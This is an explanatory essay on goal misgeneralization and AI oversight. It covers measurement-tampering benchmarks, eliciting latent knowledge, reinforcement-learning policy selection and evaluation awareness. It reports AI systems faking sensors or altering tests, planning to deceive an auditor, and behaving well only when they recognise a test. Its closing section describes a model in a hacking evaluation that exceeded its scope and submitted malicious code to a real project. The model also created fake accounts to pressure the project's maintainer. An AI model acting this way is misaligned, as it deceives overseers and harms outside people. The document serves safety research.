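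The combination would have two problems. ACE needs some conflicting examples before it can learn two useful candidates, so the first levels would have to come from a generator that varies many features before anyone knows which ones matter. Learned rewards also make mistakes on unusual inputs, so an adversary might fill its collection with levels where one candidate is malfunctioning, and a person's answer about those levels would reveal little about the intended goal.

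## Tampered measurements and questions people cannot answer

Aligned AI's CoinRun experiment relied on a person who could look at two images and recognize the right goal. For some tasks nobody can do this, because the only evidence of success comes from measurements that an AI system may have interfered with. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that make several measurements look good without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a coding model trained to pass tests might alter the tests so they always pass.

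### Diamond in a Vault

The simplest of their four datasets, Diamond in a Vault, consists of short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault, represented as an item in a list. A "protector" and a "robber" then take several actions, and three sensors check the result. One checks for something as shiny as a diamond, another for something as hard, and the third for the word "Diamond" when the program prints the vault's contents.

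In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but all three sensors still report that it is there. A rock as hard as a diamond satisfies the hardness sensor, and the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that it always reports a diamond's shine and prints the right word.

The 5,000 trusted programs contain only simple actions that never cause false sensor readings. The 20,000 untrusted programs also contain actions that can cause them, and the model gets no labels showing when this has happened.

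| | All sensors report a diamond | At least one sensor does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Diamond in the vault** | Real positive: half the trusted programs, 40% of the untrusted | Almost never happens |
| **Diamond gone** | Fake positive: 10% of the untrusted programs | Half the trusted programs, 50% of the untrusted |

Two candidate goals therefore fit the trusted programs, "the diamond is there" and "the sensors show the diamond". As with the cows and camels, the two are perfectly correlated in the source data. The mix rate here is 10%. Cows on sand and camels on grass both exist, but only one kind of conflict occurs in the vault.

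Roger and colleagues score a detection method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a real positive higher than a fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model that only predicts the sensors should score close to 0.5, unless it is more confident about real diamonds. AUROC doesn't set a cutoff between real and fake, so an operator would still have to choose one.

### Choosing a candidate without a label

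ACE normally trains its two heads to disagree in both directions. For the vault, Daniels and colleagues kept only the disagreement in which head 1 answers "no diamond" and head 2 answers "diamond". This determines, before training starts, which head to use. If the sensors are wrong, they must be reporting a diamond that isn't there, so head 1 should be the one that tracks whether the diamond is present.

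The unwanted "and" and "or" rules from the HappyFaces example are harmless here. A diamond in the vault makes every sensor read positive, so "diamond there and sensors positive" is the same rule as "diamond there", and "diamond there or sensors positive" is the same rule as "sensors positive". If head 1 is correct, a cautious operator who accepts a result only when both heads accept it gets the same verdicts as one who uses head 1 alone.

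However, the one-sided loss only makes head 1 the stricter of the two, and it could be strict about the wrong thing. The untrusted programs are more complicated than the trusted ones throughout, so head 1 might reject programs because they contain unfamiliar code, even if the diamond is safe. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that this general shift could make the heads disagree where they should agree.

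Head 1 might also learn "the sensors report a diamond and nobody has tampered with them". This rule and "the diamond is there" give different answers when somebody fakes a sensor but the diamond stays in place. Such cases make up half of the generated data, but Roger and colleagues left them out of their validation set because a detector using either rule could remove the incentive to tamper. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show which rule a head has learned.

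### ACE against a probe for tampering

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two of the four datasets and averaged the results over eight random seeds. For the vault they used CodeGen-350M, a 350-million-parameter language model for code.

For the second dataset, Generated Stories, they used Pythia-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote the stories, which are about an AI that must earn a certain profit by a deadline and sometimes plans to deceive its auditor instead. The "sensors" are GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, calling the bank and analyzing the transactions. About 10% of the untrusted examples are fake positives.

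The comparison included two simple baselines. One was a classifier trained on the trusted examples in the hope that it would generalize. The other used the model's own prediction of whether all the sensors would be positive.

The strongest competitor was a probe for evidence of tampering. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. This one learns to distinguish untrusted examples with conflicting sensor readings from trusted examples. If two sensors report a diamond and the third does not, somebody may have tried to fool all three and failed. A probe that has learned the signs of failed tampering may also recognize successful tampering. The vault's training data contain about 3,000 programs with conflicting sensor readings.

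The probe had the highest AUROC on both datasets, 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 1% of the probe on the vault and did substantially better than the baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

The gap on the vault is small compared with the variation between studies. Roger and colleagues reported only 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probe. Daniels and colleagues suspect that the underlying models differed because of random initialization and the order of the training data, and they warn against comparing scores across the two papers.

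ACE also had less information than the probe, because it ignored the sensor readings on untrusted examples. Daniels and colleagues suggest that this could be an advantage against an agent sophisticated enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt. The probe would then have no training examples, while ACE's would be unchanged.

They did not test this directly. The two datasets they left out would have been a natural place to start, since neither contains strong evidence of failed tampering. The task in the first is to judge whether a text meets a certain condition, and in the second, whether a function that passes its tests is correct. When Roger and colleagues tried their own methods on these datasets, the probe beat the simple baselines on the first but did much worse than a probe trained on the true answers. No method beat the simple baselines on the second.

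ACE's assumed mix rate also suited the data, since its lower bound of 10% was about the true share of fake positives. Someone monitoring a real agent would not know how often it tampers, and setting the bound too high could push head 1 to reject real successes.

A real agent might also learn to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues generated their examples in advance, so nothing in the benchmark adapts to the detector.

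### Two reporters with the same answers

The vault example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a model to report information that it uses but that people cannot observe.

In their scenario, an AI system operates the security equipment of a building that holds a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system takes the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences fake the video. To predict a faked video correctly, the predictor needs some internal representation of the faking, so it should contain the information that the diamond is gone.

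Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can provide training answers only for situations they understand, and at least two reporters fit those answers. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into an answer, while the human simulator computes what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

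| Situation | Is the diamond there? | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: obvious theft | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| Later: theft behind a perfect fake video | No | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters have the same loss in training, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious which one gradient training would find. Mistakes in the training answers give the simulator an advantage, because it reproduces them and so fits the data better than the translator does.

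### The impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that a version of this problem exists. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a graph of facts, decisions and rewards in which arrows show what influences what. A fact is latent for the developers if they do not observe it directly. Their feedback cannot depend directly on such a fact.

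Let Y be the fact that a question asks about and D the agent's answer. The answer D = y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the most probable value according to the agent's own model of the world:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ.

A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can therefore be honest without being truthful. The paper proves that honesty and truthfulness coincide for sufficiently capable agents whose observations determine the answer, so rewarding true answers looks like a promising way to train an honest agent.

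But somebody has to judge which answers are true. Let E be the evaluator's best guess about Y. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that always answers E, so it generalizes the human simulator to any source of feedback.

The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere. It also assumes that, as far as the developers know, the training strategy might produce any agent that performs optimally throughout training. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

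The proof compares two rewards:

U = 1 if D is the most probable true value of Y, and 0 otherwise.

Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

During training, E is always the most probable true value, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies. The paper's general result on goal misgeneralization then applies, with Ũ as the proxy, so an indifferent strategy may produce an agent that pursues Ũ. When the evaluator is wrong, this agent repeats the error and scores 0 under U.

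The paper's example is a model that judges whether code is correct. An engineer labels every training program correctly but would miss subtle bugs planted in later programs. The training labels fit both "this code is correct" and "the engineer would call this code correct".

A companion theorem covers an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes during training. Every optimal agent is then an evaluation simulator, because matching the evaluator earns more reward than answering honestly. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent's answer affects its reward but not the facts it is asked about.

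Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and agree on what each question refers to. These assumptions mostly make the task easier, so a negative result is stronger. Christiano and colleagues devote much of their report to the harder case, in which the predictor might represent a room as a huge number of particles and have no single variable for "diamond".

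"Impossibility" here means only that such a strategy cannot guarantee honesty, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the strategy is indifferent. Work on simplicity bias shows that gradient training favors some solutions over others. If a developer knew that it favored the honest reporter, their strategy would not be indifferent.

Simplicity could favor either reporter. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which might make it more complicated than the direct translator. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the direct translator becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, and they see no obvious limit to this.

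### What a second candidate adds

Multiple-hypothesis training could produce both reporters instead of leaving to chance which one is learned. The unlabelled data would need to include questions that people would answer wrongly, but nobody would have to know which questions those were.

Choosing between the reporters is much harder than choosing between the coin and the wall. If the reporters disagree about a vault and a person watches the video to decide which is right, the person's answer will by definition match a perfect human simulator's. Asking a person therefore selects the simulator, which is the wrong reporter, and asking about more vaults only adds evidence for it.

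A useful answer must use information that the simulated person lacks. Somebody could open the vault, or wait to see whether a program that passed review crashes. One such check where the hypotheses disagree would be enough to eliminate a perfect simulator of a person who only watches the video.

Christiano and colleagues consider asking a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick the operator could have thought of. That reporter would still fail when an AI system used a trick that no person understands. Each check can rule out simulators of people who know less than the checker, but nobody can check the most dangerous cases.

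The alternative is to use structural knowledge, as ACE's vault test does with the one-sided rule that a real diamond sets off all the sensors. Not every question has such a rule. An engineer, for example, can reject correct code as well as accept faulty code. If the evaluator makes both kinds of mistake, a disagreement does not show which reporter is honest.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a similar hope on language models. Methods that search for truth in a model's activations without labels may find a more prominent concept instead. If researchers extract several concepts, one of them might be truth, and combining them might help.

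One of their datasets contains public statements rated separately for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two ratings are uncorrelated. Most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about correctness. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, reports that a combination of probes based on the main directions of variation in the activations avoided this mistake. The same combination did not avoid the more prominent concept in a dataset of online comments, where the competing concepts were toxicity and other kinds of incivility.

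No technique performed reliably across the study. In a test that mixed school mathematics with political value judgments, one method treated all politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues used the true labels to decide which end of each completely unsupervised probe meant "true", which would be impossible in the intended use, where nobody has the labels. They warn in their summary that a failure in that setting could go unnoticed until it was catastrophic.

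### Using the model's internals

The theorem applies to training strategies that cannot distinguish between agents that behave equally well in training. Two reporters can give the same answers but compute them differently, so a method that examines their internals may be able to distinguish them. If it can, the theorem does not apply to it. The evaluator would be as fallible as before, but the feedback would no longer depend on answers alone. Friedl and colleagues propose feedback from interpretability methods, which analyze a network's internal workings, as a subject for future research.

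Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that "leveraging information beyond the behavior seems necessary" and looked for ways to do it. One proposal penalizes a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the finished video, but the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone.

In one counterexample, a robber fakes the camera feed first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the feed is fake, the person watching will believe the diamond is safe, whatever the robber does. A bad reporter could then answer "yes" before the predictor has worked out whether the theft takes place, so the penalty would favor the bad reporter.

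Another proposal penalizes reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator needs little more than the video, so it could work with almost any predictor, while a direct translator fits only one. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsensical answers with any predictor but its own. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two contest entries that would also penalize a reporter that is easy to convert into one that works with many predictors. The center replied that training could produce an obfuscated version of the bad reporter, which would be as hard to convert as a human simulator is to learn from scratch.

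These counterexamples are all worst cases. They show that a penalty cannot guarantee an honest reporter, but it might still work on many real models.

Roger and colleagues argue that detecting tampering may be easier than extracting arbitrary hidden knowledge. One reason is that failed attempts leave evidence, which the probe uses. Another is that the sensors agree for different reasons in real and faked successes. A safe diamond sets off all three sensors, as it does in the trusted programs, while in a faked success something else has to produce each reading. A model that predicts the readings accurately may represent this difference internally, even though it predicts the same readings in both cases.

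This signal requires several measurements or one detailed one, because a single yes-or-no reading has nothing to agree with. The signal could also help choose between two reporters without a human label. If the reporters disagree about a vault, evidence that its sensors agree for an unusual reason would favor the one that answers "no". Neither the tampering benchmark nor the ACE experiments tested this use.

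## Language-model agents whose training fits several policies

The two reporters in the vault example only answer questions, but a language-model agent also takes actions. Several policies may fit its training tasks yet act differently outside training. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) gave small language models several such policies to see which one reinforcement learning selected.

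### Alice and Bob

The main experiment gave Gemma 3 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, easy multiple-choice science questions to answer. Each question had a label above it, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", but the questions were the same in both sets.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate two characters.

| | Questions labelled A | Questions labelled B |
|---|---|---|
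| **Alice** | Answers correctly | Refuses |
| **Bob** | Refuses | Answers correctly |

Every response began with the character's name, which identified the active policy. After training on 1,500 examples, the model responded as each character about half the time.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 480 questions labelled A, rewarding each correct answer. Accuracy on set A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, averaged over five runs, while accuracy on set B fell from 0.40 to 0. The model now almost always responded as Alice. Training on set B instead made the model respond as Bob, who refused the questions in set A.

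Before this training, Gemma answered 65.1% of the questions correctly. Afterward, it could still answer the same questions under the other label, so its failure on set B was not due to a lack of ability.

If the model became Alice twice as often, its accuracy on set A should have roughly doubled. Barzdukas and colleagues think it rose less because they measured accuracy from only the model's most probable response, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. When they sampled responses at random in preliminary runs, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

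In another version, each character answered its "wrong" set with the letter after the correct one, which requires working out the correct answer first. Training on either set again reduced accuracy on the other. This version is closer to goal misgeneralization because the model uses its skill to give a wrong answer, whereas a model that refuses is not obviously pursuing a different goal.

The same pattern appeared with three other language models, one with 27 billion parameters. It also appeared when the two sets contained different kinds of questions instead of different labels.

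A larger experiment used six labels and 20 policies, one for each way of answering three labels and refusing the other three. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the rest. Barzdukas and colleagues were thinking of a deceptive model that behaves well only on training tasks. More training could teach such a model to recognize those tasks more reliably.

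They also tried labelling questions with the years 2024 to 2027. Each of three policies answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The model initially used the 2024 cutoff 78% of the time. Training on 2025 questions made it use the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time, and further training on 2026 questions made it use the 2026 cutoff 96% of the time. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Developers who regularly retrained such a model on recent tasks would fix its failures on those tasks, but it would still fail on the next year's tasks.

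Barzdukas and colleagues emphasize that the setup is artificial. None of the three policies answers 2027 questions, and neither Alice nor Bob answers both sets, so the experiments assume that the intended policy is missing from the mixture. They could make individual parts more natural, but found it difficult to do this for all of them at once. They offer the results as proof that such failures are possible and do not estimate how often they occur in ordinary training.

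### When two policies earn the same reward

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyzed an idealized model that chooses among fixed policies πᵢ. Its response y to a prompt x has probability

π(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x), where wᵢ = e^ηᵢ / Σⱼ e^ηⱼ.

Training changes only the numbers ηᵢ, which set the weights wᵢ. If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ and the whole mixture earns R̄, then ηᵢ changes at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄).

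They proved that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight gets further and further ahead, even if the other would behave better outside training.

For example, suppose two tied policies start with 30% and 10% of the weight and a worse policy has the other 60%. When the first policy reaches 62%, the second has 12%, and when the first reaches 94%, the second has less than 5%, even though both earn the same reward. If the second policy is the intended one, training longer on the same tasks makes the model less likely to use it.

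Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the second policy disappears completely. In this idealized model, it does. The rates of change in their equations add up to zero, so the sum of the η values stays constant. Since the worse policy's η falls without limit, the η of at least one tied policy must rise without limit. Only the leader's η can do this, because the difference e^−η₂ − e^−η₁ also stays constant. The second policy's share of the weight therefore shrinks to zero.

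The calendar experiment includes such a tie. The 2025 and 2026 cutoffs both answer 2025 questions correctly, so the first round of reinforcement learning could not favor either one. The examples used to create the mixture had favored the 2025 cutoff by 15% to 5%. After the first round, the 2025 cutoff's share was 81%, which left at most 19% for the 2026 cutoff, the policy that would have worked better the following year.

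### What diversification would need

If designers can score answers to questions labelled B, they already have a correct reward and can train on both sets. In the idealized model, this training would reward Alice and Bob equally and never create a policy that answers everything. Training a real network can also change the policies themselves, so the network might learn to answer both sets.

Diversification would help if designers had questions labelled B but could not score the answers. They could train two reward models on scored responses to set A and unscored responses to set B. One might learn to reward correct answers on both sets, and the other to reward correct answers on A and refusals on B. A person could choose between them by looking at one refusal of an ordinary science question.

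The designers would have to collect the unscored responses from the initial mixture, before reinforcement learning on set A. That mixture both answers and refuses questions in set B, so it produces examples of both kinds of conflict. After reinforcement learning, the model refuses every question in set B, so it no longer gives correct answers that the two reward models could score differently. As with CoinRun, the designers would also have to retrain the policy on the chosen reward.

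Daniels and colleagues tested ACE only on classifiers. Testing it on the Alice and Bob models would be a convenient next step, because the name in each response would show whether choosing a reward had changed the policy.

The calendar version is harder because nobody in 2026 has real tasks from 2027. Designers could write "Year: 2027" above old questions, which would be enough in this experiment, but real future tasks will also mention events and software that do not exist yet. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing information about time from prompts, which would give a policy less to base such a cutoff on.

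A model that can tell training from deployment presents a similar problem. Suppose one candidate goal is "follow instructions" and another is "follow instructions during training and tests". If the model recognizes every staged example as a test, both goals lead to the same behavior on every one, so the mix rate for these two goals is zero no matter how many staged examples the designers collect. Records of real use would include cases where the goals conflict, but only after the agent had acted.

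Current models often treat evaluations as tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's automated audits of its own models. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model found internal evidence that treating the situation as a test had affected a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

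### Would an agent that can do science notice?

A reader replying to the announcement of Aligned AI's CoinRun result argued that a capable enough agent might find the rival goals without any special training. On this view, AI becomes extremely dangerous once it can do science and engineering reliably, because it can then improve itself. But doing science requires an agent to notice when its assumptions stop working, think of rival hypotheses and design experiments to choose between them.

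The first time such an agent saw a coin in the middle of a level, it would notice that its past rewards fit two goals equally well. It would give them roughly equal probability, then try each one or ask a person until it was reasonably sure. An agent that could not do this would be bad at science and therefore much less dangerous. The reader allowed for exceptions, such as an agent with superhuman powers of persuasion or control of weapons.

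The argument that a capable agent can detect the ambiguity is convincing. An agent that can do original physics should be able to work out that "get the coin" and "go right" both fit its training. However, recognizing that the designers' intention is unclear does not give the agent a reason to follow that intention.

Let I be what the designers intend and U the agent's own measure of success. The value to the agent of learning I before it chooses an action a is

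E[maxₐ U(a, I)] − maxₐ E[U(a, I)],

where E is the average over the possible intentions. If U does not depend on I, the two terms are equal and the answer is worth nothing to the agent.

The robot carrying coffee past a laptop shows the difference. Asking gained it 2 points on average because its score depended on which reward its designers meant. A robot whose only goal is speed scores 12 on the straight route whichever reward they meant. It may understand that they could be worried about the laptop, but asking would only slow it down.

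A fuller version of the argument avoids this objection by covering only "value learners", agents that try to learn what people prefer and act on it. A related essay, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, proposes that sufficiently capable agents will converge on full alignment if they start close enough to it, given "enough information and good intentions". Both arguments assume that the agent wants to act on people's preferences, which goal misgeneralization puts in doubt. Designers may try to build a value learner but instead get an agent that behaves like one only during training.

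Even an agent that is really trying to learn its designers' values would need someone to give it evidence of what they intended. It could try both goals on a CoinRun level without rewards and still not learn which one the designers meant, and some experiments are too dangerous to try. Scientific skill helps such an agent ask good questions, so the argument is strongest for agents that already aim to learn the intended goal.

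### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

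In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run with simulated tools. On long tasks, the model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

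With about four clarifications, the model began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack as often as before, including in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. The researchers counted a run as continuing if the model completed, attempted or prepared for an attack.

A similar gap appeared in five of the six other models in this comparison, including models from OpenAI. But when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

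When Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave poor reasons. For example, it cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported that conclusion. The model also gave this answer more often as it got further into the task.

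### Was the goal unclear?

AISI's instructions listed some targets as out of scope but did not mention this maintainer. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had set up the task incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more creative methods. AISI also said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against social engineering.

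When Järviniemi and colleagues added an explicit prohibition, headed "DO NOT ATTACK", to the 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in three of 25 runs instead of all 25. Unclear permission may therefore explain part of the behavior. Those three runs are still worrying, although the researchers note that such a prohibition would usually be in the user's or developer's instructions rather than in a summary.

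The clarifications affected the model's answers but not its actions, and unclear instructions do not explain this difference. If the model had lacked only information about what its testers wanted, the clarifications should have changed both.

The model's hacking tasks in training may all have taken place on closed networks, where every system it could reach was a permitted target. "Attack permitted targets" and "attack whatever you can reach" would then have earned the same reward, and the incident would be a case of goal misgeneralization. Anthropic has not published enough about the training tasks to check.

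Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the difference between a question and a task would act much like the labels in the Alice and Bob experiment. They also suspect that training favored reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning was valid. They had no access to details of the training and describe their evidence as indirect. Anthropic examined its training after a similar incident involving Mythos 5, but could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning.

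In the replays, the model often correctly identified the goal its designers intended and attacked anyway, so asking it about that goal would not have solved the problem. A second copy of the model could still serve as a separate check by judging each planned action, and the system could stop if the judgment and the action conflicted. With enough clarifications, this would catch many of the attacks. The original incident included no clarifications, so the copy might well have agreed that the maintainer was simulated.

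The behavior appeared in more than one project. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios and measured how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did.

The lower rates may not mean that the newer Anthropic models are better aligned. In their written reasoning, these models suggested that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. A policy of "do not attack outsiders" and a policy of "do not attack outsiders when this might be a test" would both produce the lower rates. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Distinguishing these policies requires scenarios that models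 cannot easily recognize as tests, and AISI is working on making its simulations more realistic.
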